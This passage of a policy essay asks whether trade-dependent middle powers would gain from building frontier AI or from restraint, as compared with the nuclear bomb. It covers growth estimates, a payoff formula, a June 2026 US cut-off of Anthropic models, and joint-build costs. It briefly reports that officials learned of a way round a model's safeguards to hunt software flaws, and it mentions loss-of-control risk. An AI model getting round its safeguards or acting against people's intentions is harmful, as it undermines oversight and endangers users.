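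The weaker claim is therefore safer to apply to AI. It predicts that a trade-dependent government will be relatively easy to dissuade from racing if a supplier it can't replace wants it to stop and makes a credible threat. It doesn't predict that such a government will hold back on its own, or what it will do if its suppliers would rather sell.

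## Does pursuing frontier AI pay where pursuing the bomb cost?

Giving up the bomb was a fairly easy choice for people in South Korea and Taiwan who cared mainly about growth, because a weapons programme added nothing to growth. AI may add a lot, and if it does, the exporters and finance ministries that Solingen expected to oppose a bomb have a reason to support an AI programme. Anyone who wants to stop that programme will then have to make stronger threats or better offers than they would to stop a bomb.

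### A bomb earns nothing abroad

A weapons programme takes engineers, electricity and public money away from other industries. Solingen described such spending as unproductive and inflationary. The state pays people who make nothing that consumers or foreign customers can buy, so people have more money to spend on the same supply of goods, and prices rise.

Nuclear power has commercial value, but a country can run or sell reactors without a weapons programme. Miller's work suggests that suspicion of such a programme would put that business at risk.

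A bomb may still deter an invasion or win a leader support, but neither benefit reaches an exporter's order book.

AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, like electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve give three marks of such a technology: it spreads widely, it leads to many further inventions, and the core technology keeps improving. They think AI has all three and will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

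*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, argues that talk of an arms race harms middle powers. The leading AI companies may be in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, but countries aren't, because one country can become more productive without making another less so. Components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods, and a national AI industry needs many of them. A middle power is therefore better off securing its place in these production networks than siding with the United States or China.

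This is a sensible objection to the military comparison, but it implies that restraint would be harder to obtain. A government that sees AI as a weapon might consider giving it up if others did too, but it would be very unlikely to do so if it saw AI as a technology like electricity.

### The same model does both jobs

Nuclear technology has a rough physical boundary between peaceful and military use. The low-enriched uranium that fuels most power stations can't be used in a bomb without much more enrichment, and inspectors can measure enrichment and track plutonium. Reprocessing plants blur the boundary, but it was clear enough to support the NPT's bargain.

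A frontier AI model has no equivalent boundary between civilian and military use. A developer trains one general model, and its users decide what to do with it. The same model can help a bank find faults in its own software and help an intelligence service find faults in someone else's. Planning deliveries for a supermarket chain is much the same problem as planning supplies for an army.

A country that holds back therefore takes commercial and strategic losses together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a "dependency dilemma". A country that relies on American or Chinese systems may lose access to them at any time. If it limits its use of AI to avoid this, it could fall behind in industry, science and military power at once, and the gaps may grow. The essay argues for a multinational project to build frontier models,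 and that argument is stronger if both alternatives look bad. But it is probably right that a government can't give up the strategic value of a frontier model and keep the commercial value.

Civilian and military uses of AI can be partly separated. Developers can refuse certain customers or requests, and an army also needs classified data, sensors and weapons that no general model provides. These barriers restrict how people use the capability but don't remove it, and a government could lift them fairly quickly in a crisis.

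A limit on AI would probably have to be set by how capable models are, with any use allowed below the limit. The economic cost of accepting it is the extra value that models above the limit would provide. That cost could be small or very large, depending on how much economies gain from AI and how much of the gain comes from the most capable models.

### How much growth might AI bring?

The most useful estimates for several of these countries come from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues multiplied three quantities for each sector of seven large economies.

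They first estimated that AI improves a worker's performance on a single task by 30 per cent, the average of the three most precise experimental results. Experiments have found gains of about 14 per cent in customer service and up to 56 per cent in coding. Next they estimated that AI could speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in finance or software and 10 to 30 per cent in farming or construction. Last, they projected how many firms would use AI in their core business by 2034, assuming that it spreads as slowly as electricity did, as fast as mobile phones did, or at a pace in between.

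The authors estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) in the United States and Britain over the next ten years, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Japan and Italy. Japan gains less because it has more manufacturing and fewer of the office-based services where AI helps most, and because the authors expect its firms to adopt AI more slowly. Germany has a similar mix of industries but will probably adopt AI faster.

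These gains are substantial relative to recent growth. Labour productivity in the same seven countries grew by an average of only 0.6 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD report that Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) summarises. At the top of its range, Japan's annual gain from AI would exceed that average growth from all sources. Adding 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for ten years would leave income roughly 2 to 8 per cent higher than otherwise.

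South Korea is not in that group, but IMF staff made a separate estimate for it. In their model, AI can replace workers in some tasks, make them more useful in others, and raise productivity across all jobs. Korean output rises by 4.2 to 12.6 per cent, depending on which of these effects operate, though the timing is uncertain. On their assumptions, population ageing would cut output by 16.5 per cent between 2023 and 2050, and AI could offset much of that loss. A government facing a shrinking workforce therefore has a stronger motive to pursue AI than the growth figures alone suggest, and Japan is in a similar position.

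Estimates for the United States cover a wider range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) models 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, expects growth in labour productivity to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, as Feng reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026). BMO, a Canadian bank, puts most private-sector estimates for generative AI at 0.1 to 0.3 points a year.

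*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios for the American economy in which AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. It is 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year by then, and nearly a fifth of workers in those jobs are unemployed.

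The authors don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and when they entered the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. The Anthropic Institute, whose parent company sells frontier AI, published the paper, but the authors write that the views are their own.

Ben Moll and Alex Imas think the extreme case is very unlikely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they expect AI's abilities to keep increasing very fast, but think growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That would still be enormous, since an economy growing at 4.7 per cent a year doubles in size in 15 years.

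AI may increase trade as well as output. WTO economists estimate that it could raise world trade by 34 to 37 per cent by 2040, partly by lowering trade costs. According to Reuters' *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025), the same study projects a gain in world GDP of 12 to 13 per cent. Governments that depend on exports would notice that the projected gain in trade is nearly three times the gain in GDP.

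### Why economists disagree

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise American total factor productivity by 0.66 per cent over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, using the same formula, predicted 6.8 per cent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to both forecasts alongside those for Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios.

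| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which firms actually use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30* | 0.45* | 0.80* |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
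| Resulting productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

*Measured in logarithms. A value of 0.80 means that the cost falls by about 55 per cent.

Acemoglu's figure is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.0066. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about them compound. Aghion and Bunel assumed three times as many affected tasks, about twice as much use and 1.5 times the cost saving, which together explain nearly all of the tenfold difference between their figure and his.

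Forecasters disagree partly because they assume different AI capabilities. The OECD economists rated tasks by what language models could do in 2023, with or without extra software built on top. Models have improved a great deal since then. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make them three times more efficient each year. The lowest of the older forecasts are therefore based on outdated AI, and AI could probably affect a larger share of tasks than Acemoglu assumed.

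The other main dispute is about bottlenecks, and better models don't settle it. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, tasks depend on one another. If AI makes reviewing contracts almost free, a construction firm still needs people to pour concrete, which limits how much it can build. Similarly, AI may produce research ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy while people kept spending heavily on the automated goods. Firms would also have to find buyers and keep investing, AI research would have to speed itself up dramatically, and AI-driven cyber incidents would have to be kept from destroying much of the value created. They doubt that all of this will happen together.

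It seems reasonable to expect AI to add between a few tenths of a percentage point and one point to annual growth in a country like Japan or South Korea over the next decade, though much more is possible. Even the low end would be an economic gain, which a nuclear weapons programme was not expected to bring.

### An illustrative payoff formula

A simple formula can combine the different effects of AI and the bomb on growth with what trading partners do. The formula is illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. "Pursuit" means building frontier AI, or a bomb, instead of holding back.

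**net gain from pursuit = b − c + (r − p·d)·x**

Everything is a share of national income in a typical year:

- **b** is the direct benefit that the country would miss by holding back.
- **c** is the cost of the programme.
- **x** is the share of income that depends on foreign partners.
- **r** is the extra external income that pursuit brings in, per unit of x. If r is 0.03, external income grows by 3 per cent.
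- **p** is the chance that partners punish the country.
- **d** is the share of external income that it loses if they do.

The last part, (r − p·d)·x, is the trade term. If a country earns 40 per cent of its income from foreign partners, x = 0.4. A bomb brings in no trade, so r = 0. If there is an even chance of sanctions (p = 0.5) and they would cost a fifth of external income (d = 0.2), the trade term is (0 − 0.5 × 0.2) × 0.4 = −0.04, a loss of 4 per cent of national income.

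For AI today, suppose pursuit raises external income by 3 per cent and the chance of punishment is 5 per cent. The trade term is then (0.03 − 0.05 × 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.008, a gain of 0.8 per cent. If partners signed a treaty limiting frontier AI and enforced it as firmly as in the bomb example, the chance of punishment would rise to 50 per cent and the trade term would become (0.03 − 0.5 × 0.2) × 0.4 = −0.028, a loss of 2.8 per cent.

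| Case (invented numbers) | r | p | d | Trade term at x = 0.1 | At x = 0.4 | At x = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bomb | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.0% | −4.0% | −8.0% |
| AI today | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.2 | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.6% |
| AI under an enforced treaty | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7% | −2.8% | −5.6% |

A state's trading partners determine whether trade is a reason to pursue a technology or to hold back, through what they reward and punish. Integration only strengthens the incentive they create. Solingen predicts that the most open economies have the most to lose from pursuing the bomb, but today they have the most to gain from pursuing AI. South Korea could therefore have been easy to dissuade from building the bomb in the 1970s and eager to pursue AI now, even if the same kind of coalition governed it both times.

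The trade term changes sign where p·d equals r. With a penalty of a fifth of external income, that happens at a 15 per cent chance of punishment, whatever the value of x, so partners could remove the trade incentive without making punishment likely. A milder penalty would have to be more reliable. If partners were willing to take away only a twentieth of external income, the chance of punishment would have to reach 60 per cent.

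The value of r is the shakiest part of the AI example. There is good evidence that AI is raising some countries' external income. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that AI-driven demand is benefiting countries integrated into the technology supply chain. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that by October the strongest performers were economies with deep ties to AI hardware and little exposure to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East.

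However, these countries earn the money by selling chips and equipment to other people's AI projects, and they could keep doing so without training a frontier model of their own. If a domestic programme brought in no extra foreign income, r would be zero and the trade term for AI today would be −0.4 per cent.

The trade loss of 2.8 per cent under a treaty would deter a government only if b − c were smaller than that. The OECD estimates for Japan, 2 to 8 per cent of income after ten years, are mostly above 2.8 per cent, so even an enforced treaty might fail if the whole gain depended on pursuing frontier AI and the programme were cheap.

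But the estimates measure what countries gain when their firms use AI. Filippucci and colleagues say that these gains require access to the world's most advanced models, which is a separate matter from whether a country has to build them itself. If it can buy that access, b is only a fraction of the total gain.

As for c, the essay on mid-sized economies estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which may rise to several billion within a few years. It compares training to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and everyday use to printing copies. Several billion dollars is well under 1 per cent of Japan's or South Korea's annual income, so either country could afford to train a single model. Staying at the frontier costs much more, because rivals keep building larger data centres and training new models. When the essay appeared,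 American technology companies had announced over $300 billion of AI investment in a single year.

The formula leaves out two things that could change a government's decision. It treats the country as a single decision-maker, whereas in Solingen's theory a government cares most about the groups that keep it in power. It also treats p as independent of r, but partners that profit from a country's AI industry may be less willing to punish it, because they would lose something too. Other countries would have lost some reactor sales by sanctioning South Korea over a bomb, whereas sanctions on a major supplier of memory chips would disrupt the AI projects of the countries imposing them.

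### What if the gains don't arrive?

So far AI has had little visible effect on national productivity. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between the two across the American economy, but found gains of around 30 per cent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, 2026). American productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the change predates generative AI. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) notes that productivity grew just 0.2 per cent over a year after adjusting for how hard people and machines were worked.

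Some of the most direct evidence comes from South Korea, where the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 workers in mid-2025. Those who used generative AI had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half a week. If they had turned all of this time into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 1 per cent, roughly a quarter of the 3.9 per cent by which the Korean economy grew over the period, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. But Kim reports in *Bank of Korea report* that the correlation between the time workers saved and the growth in the work they completed was zero. The self-employed, professionals and heavy users did produce more, but most employees apparently had no reason to use the time they saved for more work.

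The central bank describes this as an early stage. Firms have to reorganise work before a new technology raises productivity, and in 2024 only 9.6 per cent of Korean companies had adopted AI, compared with 51.8 per cent of workers. American firms show a similar pattern. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lagged behind those executives perceived. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, so the delay with AI is weak evidence that the gains will never come, but it is a fair reason to doubt that they will come within one government's term.

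Disappointing results would reduce b, so states would give up less by holding back. That wouldn't necessarily make governments more willing to hold back, because governments and firms act on what they expect. An exporter that thinks AI will transform its industry in five years will want its country to keep up now, even if there is no gain in this year's productivity figures. India's nuclear scientists also promised great benefits to come, but they had to persuade politicians and the public. Private investors, including many of the firms in an internationalizing coalition, are already convinced enough of AI's promise to spend their own money on it.

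Expectations can collapse, however. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that a reassessment of AI profits could reduce investment and cause financial markets to fall abruptly. This could happen even if AI raised productivity, because competition might keep AI companies from profiting much. Economies that sell hardware to those companies would quickly lose external income, so both b and r would look smaller. Restraint might be easiest to negotiate just after such a crash, when governments had less to give up, though they might also be desperate for any source of growth.

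Pursuing AI would still pay, unlike pursuing the bomb, if it added only a few tenths of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. EIG (2026), an American think tank, calculates that raising this growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent would leave GDP per person 7 per cent higher after a decade. That gain is substantial but not unprecedented, since productivity growth was close to 3 per cent during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004.

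### Costs that growth figures leave out

The growth estimates count what AI produces when it works. Korinek and colleagues state that their model omits catastrophic risks, and the OECD method doesn't account for them either. Accidents, attacks and loss of control, where AI systems act against people's intentions and people can't stop them, could all reduce income or cause much worse harm. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers discuss possible futures ranging from beneficial superintelligence to human extinction. GDP is a poor guide even to small harms, because spending on repairs counts as output.

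One could add the term − q·L to the formula, where q is the extra chance of a disaster from this country's pursuit and L is the income lost if it happens. Suppose a disaster would cost half a year's income. In the invented example of AI today, an added risk of 1.6 per cent a year would cancel the trade gain of 0.8 per cent. The calculation doesn't work for extinction, since there would be no later income to compare the loss with, and many people would refuse to accept any appreciable risk of extinction in exchange for growth.

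This is a serious objection to treating frontier AI as a plain economic good. It is less clear whether it changes what a middle power does on its own, because q covers only the risk which that country adds. If American and Chinese developers carry on, most of the danger remains whether or not South Korea trains a frontier model. If Korean pursuit accounted for a tenth of that 1.6 per cent, the expected cost would fall to 0.08 per cent of income, a tenth of the trade gain. A government could therefore believe that frontier AI is very dangerous and still calculate that it gains by taking part.

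The calculation changes if one country's restraint leads others to hold back too, since each then avoids a much larger share of the risk. This is the usual argument for a treaty. The calculation may also change for states that control a chokepoint. Taiwan or the Netherlands would reduce the danger only slightly by not training a model, but might reduce it much more by withholding exports from every leading developer.

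## Must a trading economy build frontier AI, or can it buy access?

A shipyard in Ulsan that plans its work with AI gets the same benefit whether a Korean or an American company trained the model. If most of the growth from AI comes from this kind of use, South Korea could leave frontier models to foreign companies and keep nearly all of the gain. But if a country must own a frontier model to be sure of access to one, even the mildest form of restraint becomes very expensive.

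### Using a technology and inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic leadership depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology than on inventing it. In his account, the benefits come slowly, from the many industries that adopt the technology, so the advantage goes to the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to put it to work. For these technologies, he disagrees with the more common view that a country pulls ahead by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits before competitors arrive.

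Ding's evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese firms were so strong in memory chips and consumer electronics. In his account, Japan fell short because American firms in ordinary industries made wider use of computers. By the same reasoning, slow adoption of AI by Korean companies should worry the South Korean government more than the lack of a frontier model.

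However, Ding studies competition between great powers that could all get hold of the technologies. Britain banned the export of many kinds of machinery until 1843, but machines and mechanics got out anyway, and once a machine was running in an American workshop, nobody in Britain could switch it off. American AI companies mostly keep their best models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Ding's cases are good evidence that a country can prosper with technology others invented, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when the supplier can withdraw the technology.

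Leicht and Ball (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think the race middle powers can compete in, and even lead, is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that AI creates value only in combination with other things, such as factories and skilled workers, most of which are outside the United States. Most of the added value should therefore also arise outside the United States, as long as factories there have access to the models.

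### Would a cheaper model do?

A country might not need the best models. Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that these limit what frontier developers can charge. When the essay appeared, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, about 22 times as much. Many companies might pay a great deal to avoid losing access to a frontier model, but competition between models of similar quality keeps prices well below that, so users get most of the value.

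Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that near-frontier open-weight models are so cheap that governments have only a weak commercial case for spending heavily to reproduce one. These models are also safer to depend on in one respect, because no foreign government can recall a copy that a company in Osaka has already downloaded. But the company still needs chips to run it, and nobody is obliged to release the next version.

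Open-weight developers may also find it harder to keep up. Leicht (2026) points out in *The Moonshot* that followers learn from frontier models they can see and use, for example through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. If the US government restricted the strongest models to a few approved users, followers would have much less to learn from.

### The June 2026 cut-off

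In June 2026 the United States restricted its strongest models, and its allies lost access without warning. On 9 June Anthropic had released Mythos 5, its most capable model, and Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. On 12 June it received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Brookings explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

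The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards and use it to look for security flaws in software. The company, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, replied that the method had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, frontier developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

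The government eased the restrictions in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept its restrictions on Fable. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was limiting the model to a small group of partners, known to the government, because officials had asked it to. Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to The Stack. OpenAI objected to making this a permanent practice, partly because it would keep the best tools from users and partners abroad.

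On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and the company restored Fable worldwide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says the standoff settled into a fragile truce. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the controls. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the government later lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 too.

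### How allied governments reacted

The European Commission cautioned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, insisted that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. She also called for faster steps to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). In a speech in Dublin, Carney argued that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

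The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France the following week and discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). At a closed lunch, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing binding came of it.

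So these governments wanted more dependable access to American models and less need for it, and none responded by proposing to use less AI.

The cut-off may have made restraint harder to argue for. In the 1970s Taiwan could keep its American reactor fuel by giving up reprocessing. Allied governments had no such choice in June, because nothing they had done caused the cut-off. Leicht thinks Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and didn't seriously consider its allies. Customers who can be cut off however they behave have less reason to comply with a supplier's terms and more reason to make the goods themselves.

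The precedent mattered more than the direct damage, which was probably small. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few firms could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Customers had to use the next best model for less than three weeks.

The allies were also lucky that American customers lost access too, even though the directive covered only foreigners. Those customers presumably wanted it back. If AI companies get better at checking nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing American businesses, and the next cut-off might last longer.

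### When is it cheap to do without a frontier model?

How much a country would lose in a longer cut-off depends on how much better the best AI systems are than open-source or other cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy and two coauthors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call this gap the "frontier premium". In October 2026 they used the size of this premium and the speed of AI progress to define four possible worlds for middle powers.

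Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, partly because developers have learned to block distillation and guard their methods. Huge amounts of compute drive the gains, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models, so only some countries have them.

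The names of the other three worlds suggest which of the remaining combinations each one fits. The table adds a judgement of what a middle power would lose in each world by giving up frontier development.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage: very little | Tiered Access: a moderate amount, depending on the access it gets |
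| Fast progress | Transform or Die: little, though slow adoption would cost a lot | Chokepoint World: possibly a great deal |

If the premium is small, a state can run an open-weight model or switch suppliers, so owning a frontier model adds little. Fast progress would still force companies to reorganise quickly or lose business to foreign competitors, but they would have to do this even if their country had its own model. If the premium is large and progress is slow, a country that loses access falls behind by a fairly predictable amount and has time to negotiate. Giving up frontier development looks seriously dangerous only in Chokepoint World, where the premium is large and progress is fast, because the gap keeps growing while the country waits.

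It isn't clear which of these worlds is closest. The Carnegie paper describes the June restrictions as the beginnings of Chokepoint World, whereas Silicon Continent points out that the leading models have stayed close together in quality. The two variables may move together, since ever larger data centres can speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to limit frontier AI, because a limit would seem most urgent when progress is fast. But a middle power would give up much less by not building if an effective limit also held back the leaders. If the leading developers all had to stop at the same level of capability, cheaper models would gradually catch up and the premium would shrink.

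### What would it cost to build one together?

Leicht, also at Carnegie, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier developer. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres in particular might be off by a lot.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
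| Measures to keep voters on side, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Compute until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the work | 3 |

This is far more than the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train one leading model. A frontier developer also needs compute for experiments and for running its own coding agents, which write and test software and already do much of the work in a leading lab. The project would save some money at first because it would have few customers to serve. But it would have to pay researchers in cash what American companies pay in shares, including $5–8 million a year each for about 150 senior people.

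Leicht thinks the most likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. They could afford $125 billion a year, which is roughly half a per cent of their combined national income, so the obstacles are mainly political.

The project would need American chips, and a government that restricts exports of frontier models would be reluctant to sell its allies the chips to build their own. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia depends on these supplies, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for the project. He calls this a highly risky bet.

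Washington could also draw members away one at a time, for example by offering data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. If so, two of the states that best fit Solingen's theory would probably stay out more because of their alliances than because of trade.

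Researchers from American labs would also bring useful methods, but each recruit will know less as the labs divide up their secrets more carefully. American companies might refuse to let a competitor use their best coding agents. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if things went well. During that time voters might turn against AI, and governments would be spending heavily to build AI that frightened them. The finished model would stay competitive for only about three months, so the project would need enough customers to pay for the next one.

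Leicht sees little point in a cheaper "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States restricts access to its best models, a second-best model won't be good enough, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. This seems too stark, because if access is tiered, a decent domestic model would limit the damage from a cut-off and make it easier to refuse bad terms. Leicht himself accepts that followers reduce American leverage a little.

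He doesn't expect governments to attempt the full project: "In the real world, none of this will happen." For now, he thinks they should manage their dependence. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* sets out how and why middle powers should import frontier AI. Brookings sees a similar funding gap even for a narrower effort focused on industrial AI, which would take several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions.

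### Is it worth the price as insurance?

If foreign models are available and good, a country gains from having its own mainly when it loses access to them. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a joint project costs half a per cent of national income a year and fully replaces foreign models. It pays for itself if

**frontier premium × share of the year without access > 0.5% of income**

where the premium is also a share of income. If the premium is worth 1 per cent of income, the country would have to expect to be cut off for more than half of the year. At 5 per cent, the threshold falls to a tenth of the year, or about five weeks. A cut-off as long as June's, repeated every year, would justify the project only if the premium were worth about 10 per cent of income. That is more than Japan's entire gain from AI after ten years in even the highest OECD estimate, and the premium is only part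 of that gain.

This calculation leaves out military uses and the disruption from a sudden loss of access, both of which strengthen the case for building. It also assumes that the project succeeds and that the United States doesn't retaliate. In Chokepoint World, the premium could be much larger and the cut-off permanent, in which case even $500 billion might be cheap.

### Does restraint invite weakness?

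*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* is more hopeful about a joint project. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that total would include someone who grew up in France and works in California, and the project would have to persuade that person to leave. The essay also says that Europe has 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, while American firms have nearly three-quarters.

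The essay summarizes the dependency dilemma as "dependency invites exploitation, but restraint invites weakness". In both the essay and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the longer memo behind it, the weakness comes from using less AI, so the line is not an argument against any limit on AI, though it can sound like one out of context. A country that buys the best models and uses them heavily avoids this weakness even if it never trains one.

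A state that buys access still risks exploitation. The memo's examples include data theft, restricted service, withheld capabilities and unfavourable terms of trade. The dilemma is therefore a good reason to worry about a supplier's reliability, but it would be a reason to build only if no supplier could be made reliable enough.

### What would make a promise of access credible?

Outside Chokepoint World, reliable access would give a trading economy most of the economic benefit of building frontier AI at a small fraction of the price. But an AI company can't guarantee access by itself. In June, Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers but legally couldn't, so a contract with a company secures access only as long as the US government lets the company honour it.

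Forethought suggests that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, adopt AI so widely that AI companies would lose a lot by cutting them off, and invest in those companies. These steps would give the companies more reason to lobby Washington and might shorten a cut-off. They wouldn't have kept Fable running in Tokyo, because the directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were. Wide adoption also makes a cut-off more painful for the adopting country.

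A commitment from the US government would be worth more, especially if officials couldn't easily revoke it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could require the government to give notice and publish its reasons before a cut-off. A rule of equal treatment would be stronger still, allowing the United States to withdraw a model from allied users only if it also withdrew it from Americans. Every cut-off would then hurt the United States too, as happened by accident in June.

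The promise is also more credible if the United States would lose something by breaking it. Winter-Levy and coauthors think leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost every future. Leicht doubts that economic interdependence constrains the current administration, but his coercion shield relies on it. If threats over lithography machines and memory could keep chips flowing to a rival project, the same threats could probably protect access to models without the $500 billion. Leicht acknowledges that the shield would use up leverage the coalition could otherwise use to secure access.

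Access also requires concessions. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects to the idea that Europe should offer almost anything for frontier models, including energy and permitting incentives for American companies. Chatham House warns that countries which align with one superpower may have to adopt its standards and values, and have few options if its priorities change. A buyer with a usable alternative can more easily refuse such terms.

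Buyers can also prepare for a broken promise. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips, making it easy to move work between suppliers, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Buyers of nuclear fuel have another safeguard, a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries that can't get fuel through the market or from other governments. An AI equivalent might be a copy of a frontier model that an ally could run in its own secure data centre if the normal service stopped. American officials who worry about leaks would probably resist this for the newest models, but they might accept it for models a year old.

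## Who inside these economies would gain or lose from AI restraint?

A government that settles for buying foreign models still has to decide whether to support limits on them. In Solingen's account, exporters were the main domestic supporters of nuclear restraint. But many of the largest exporters in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands now supply the AI industry, so limits on AI could reduce their sales.

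### What exporters earn from the race

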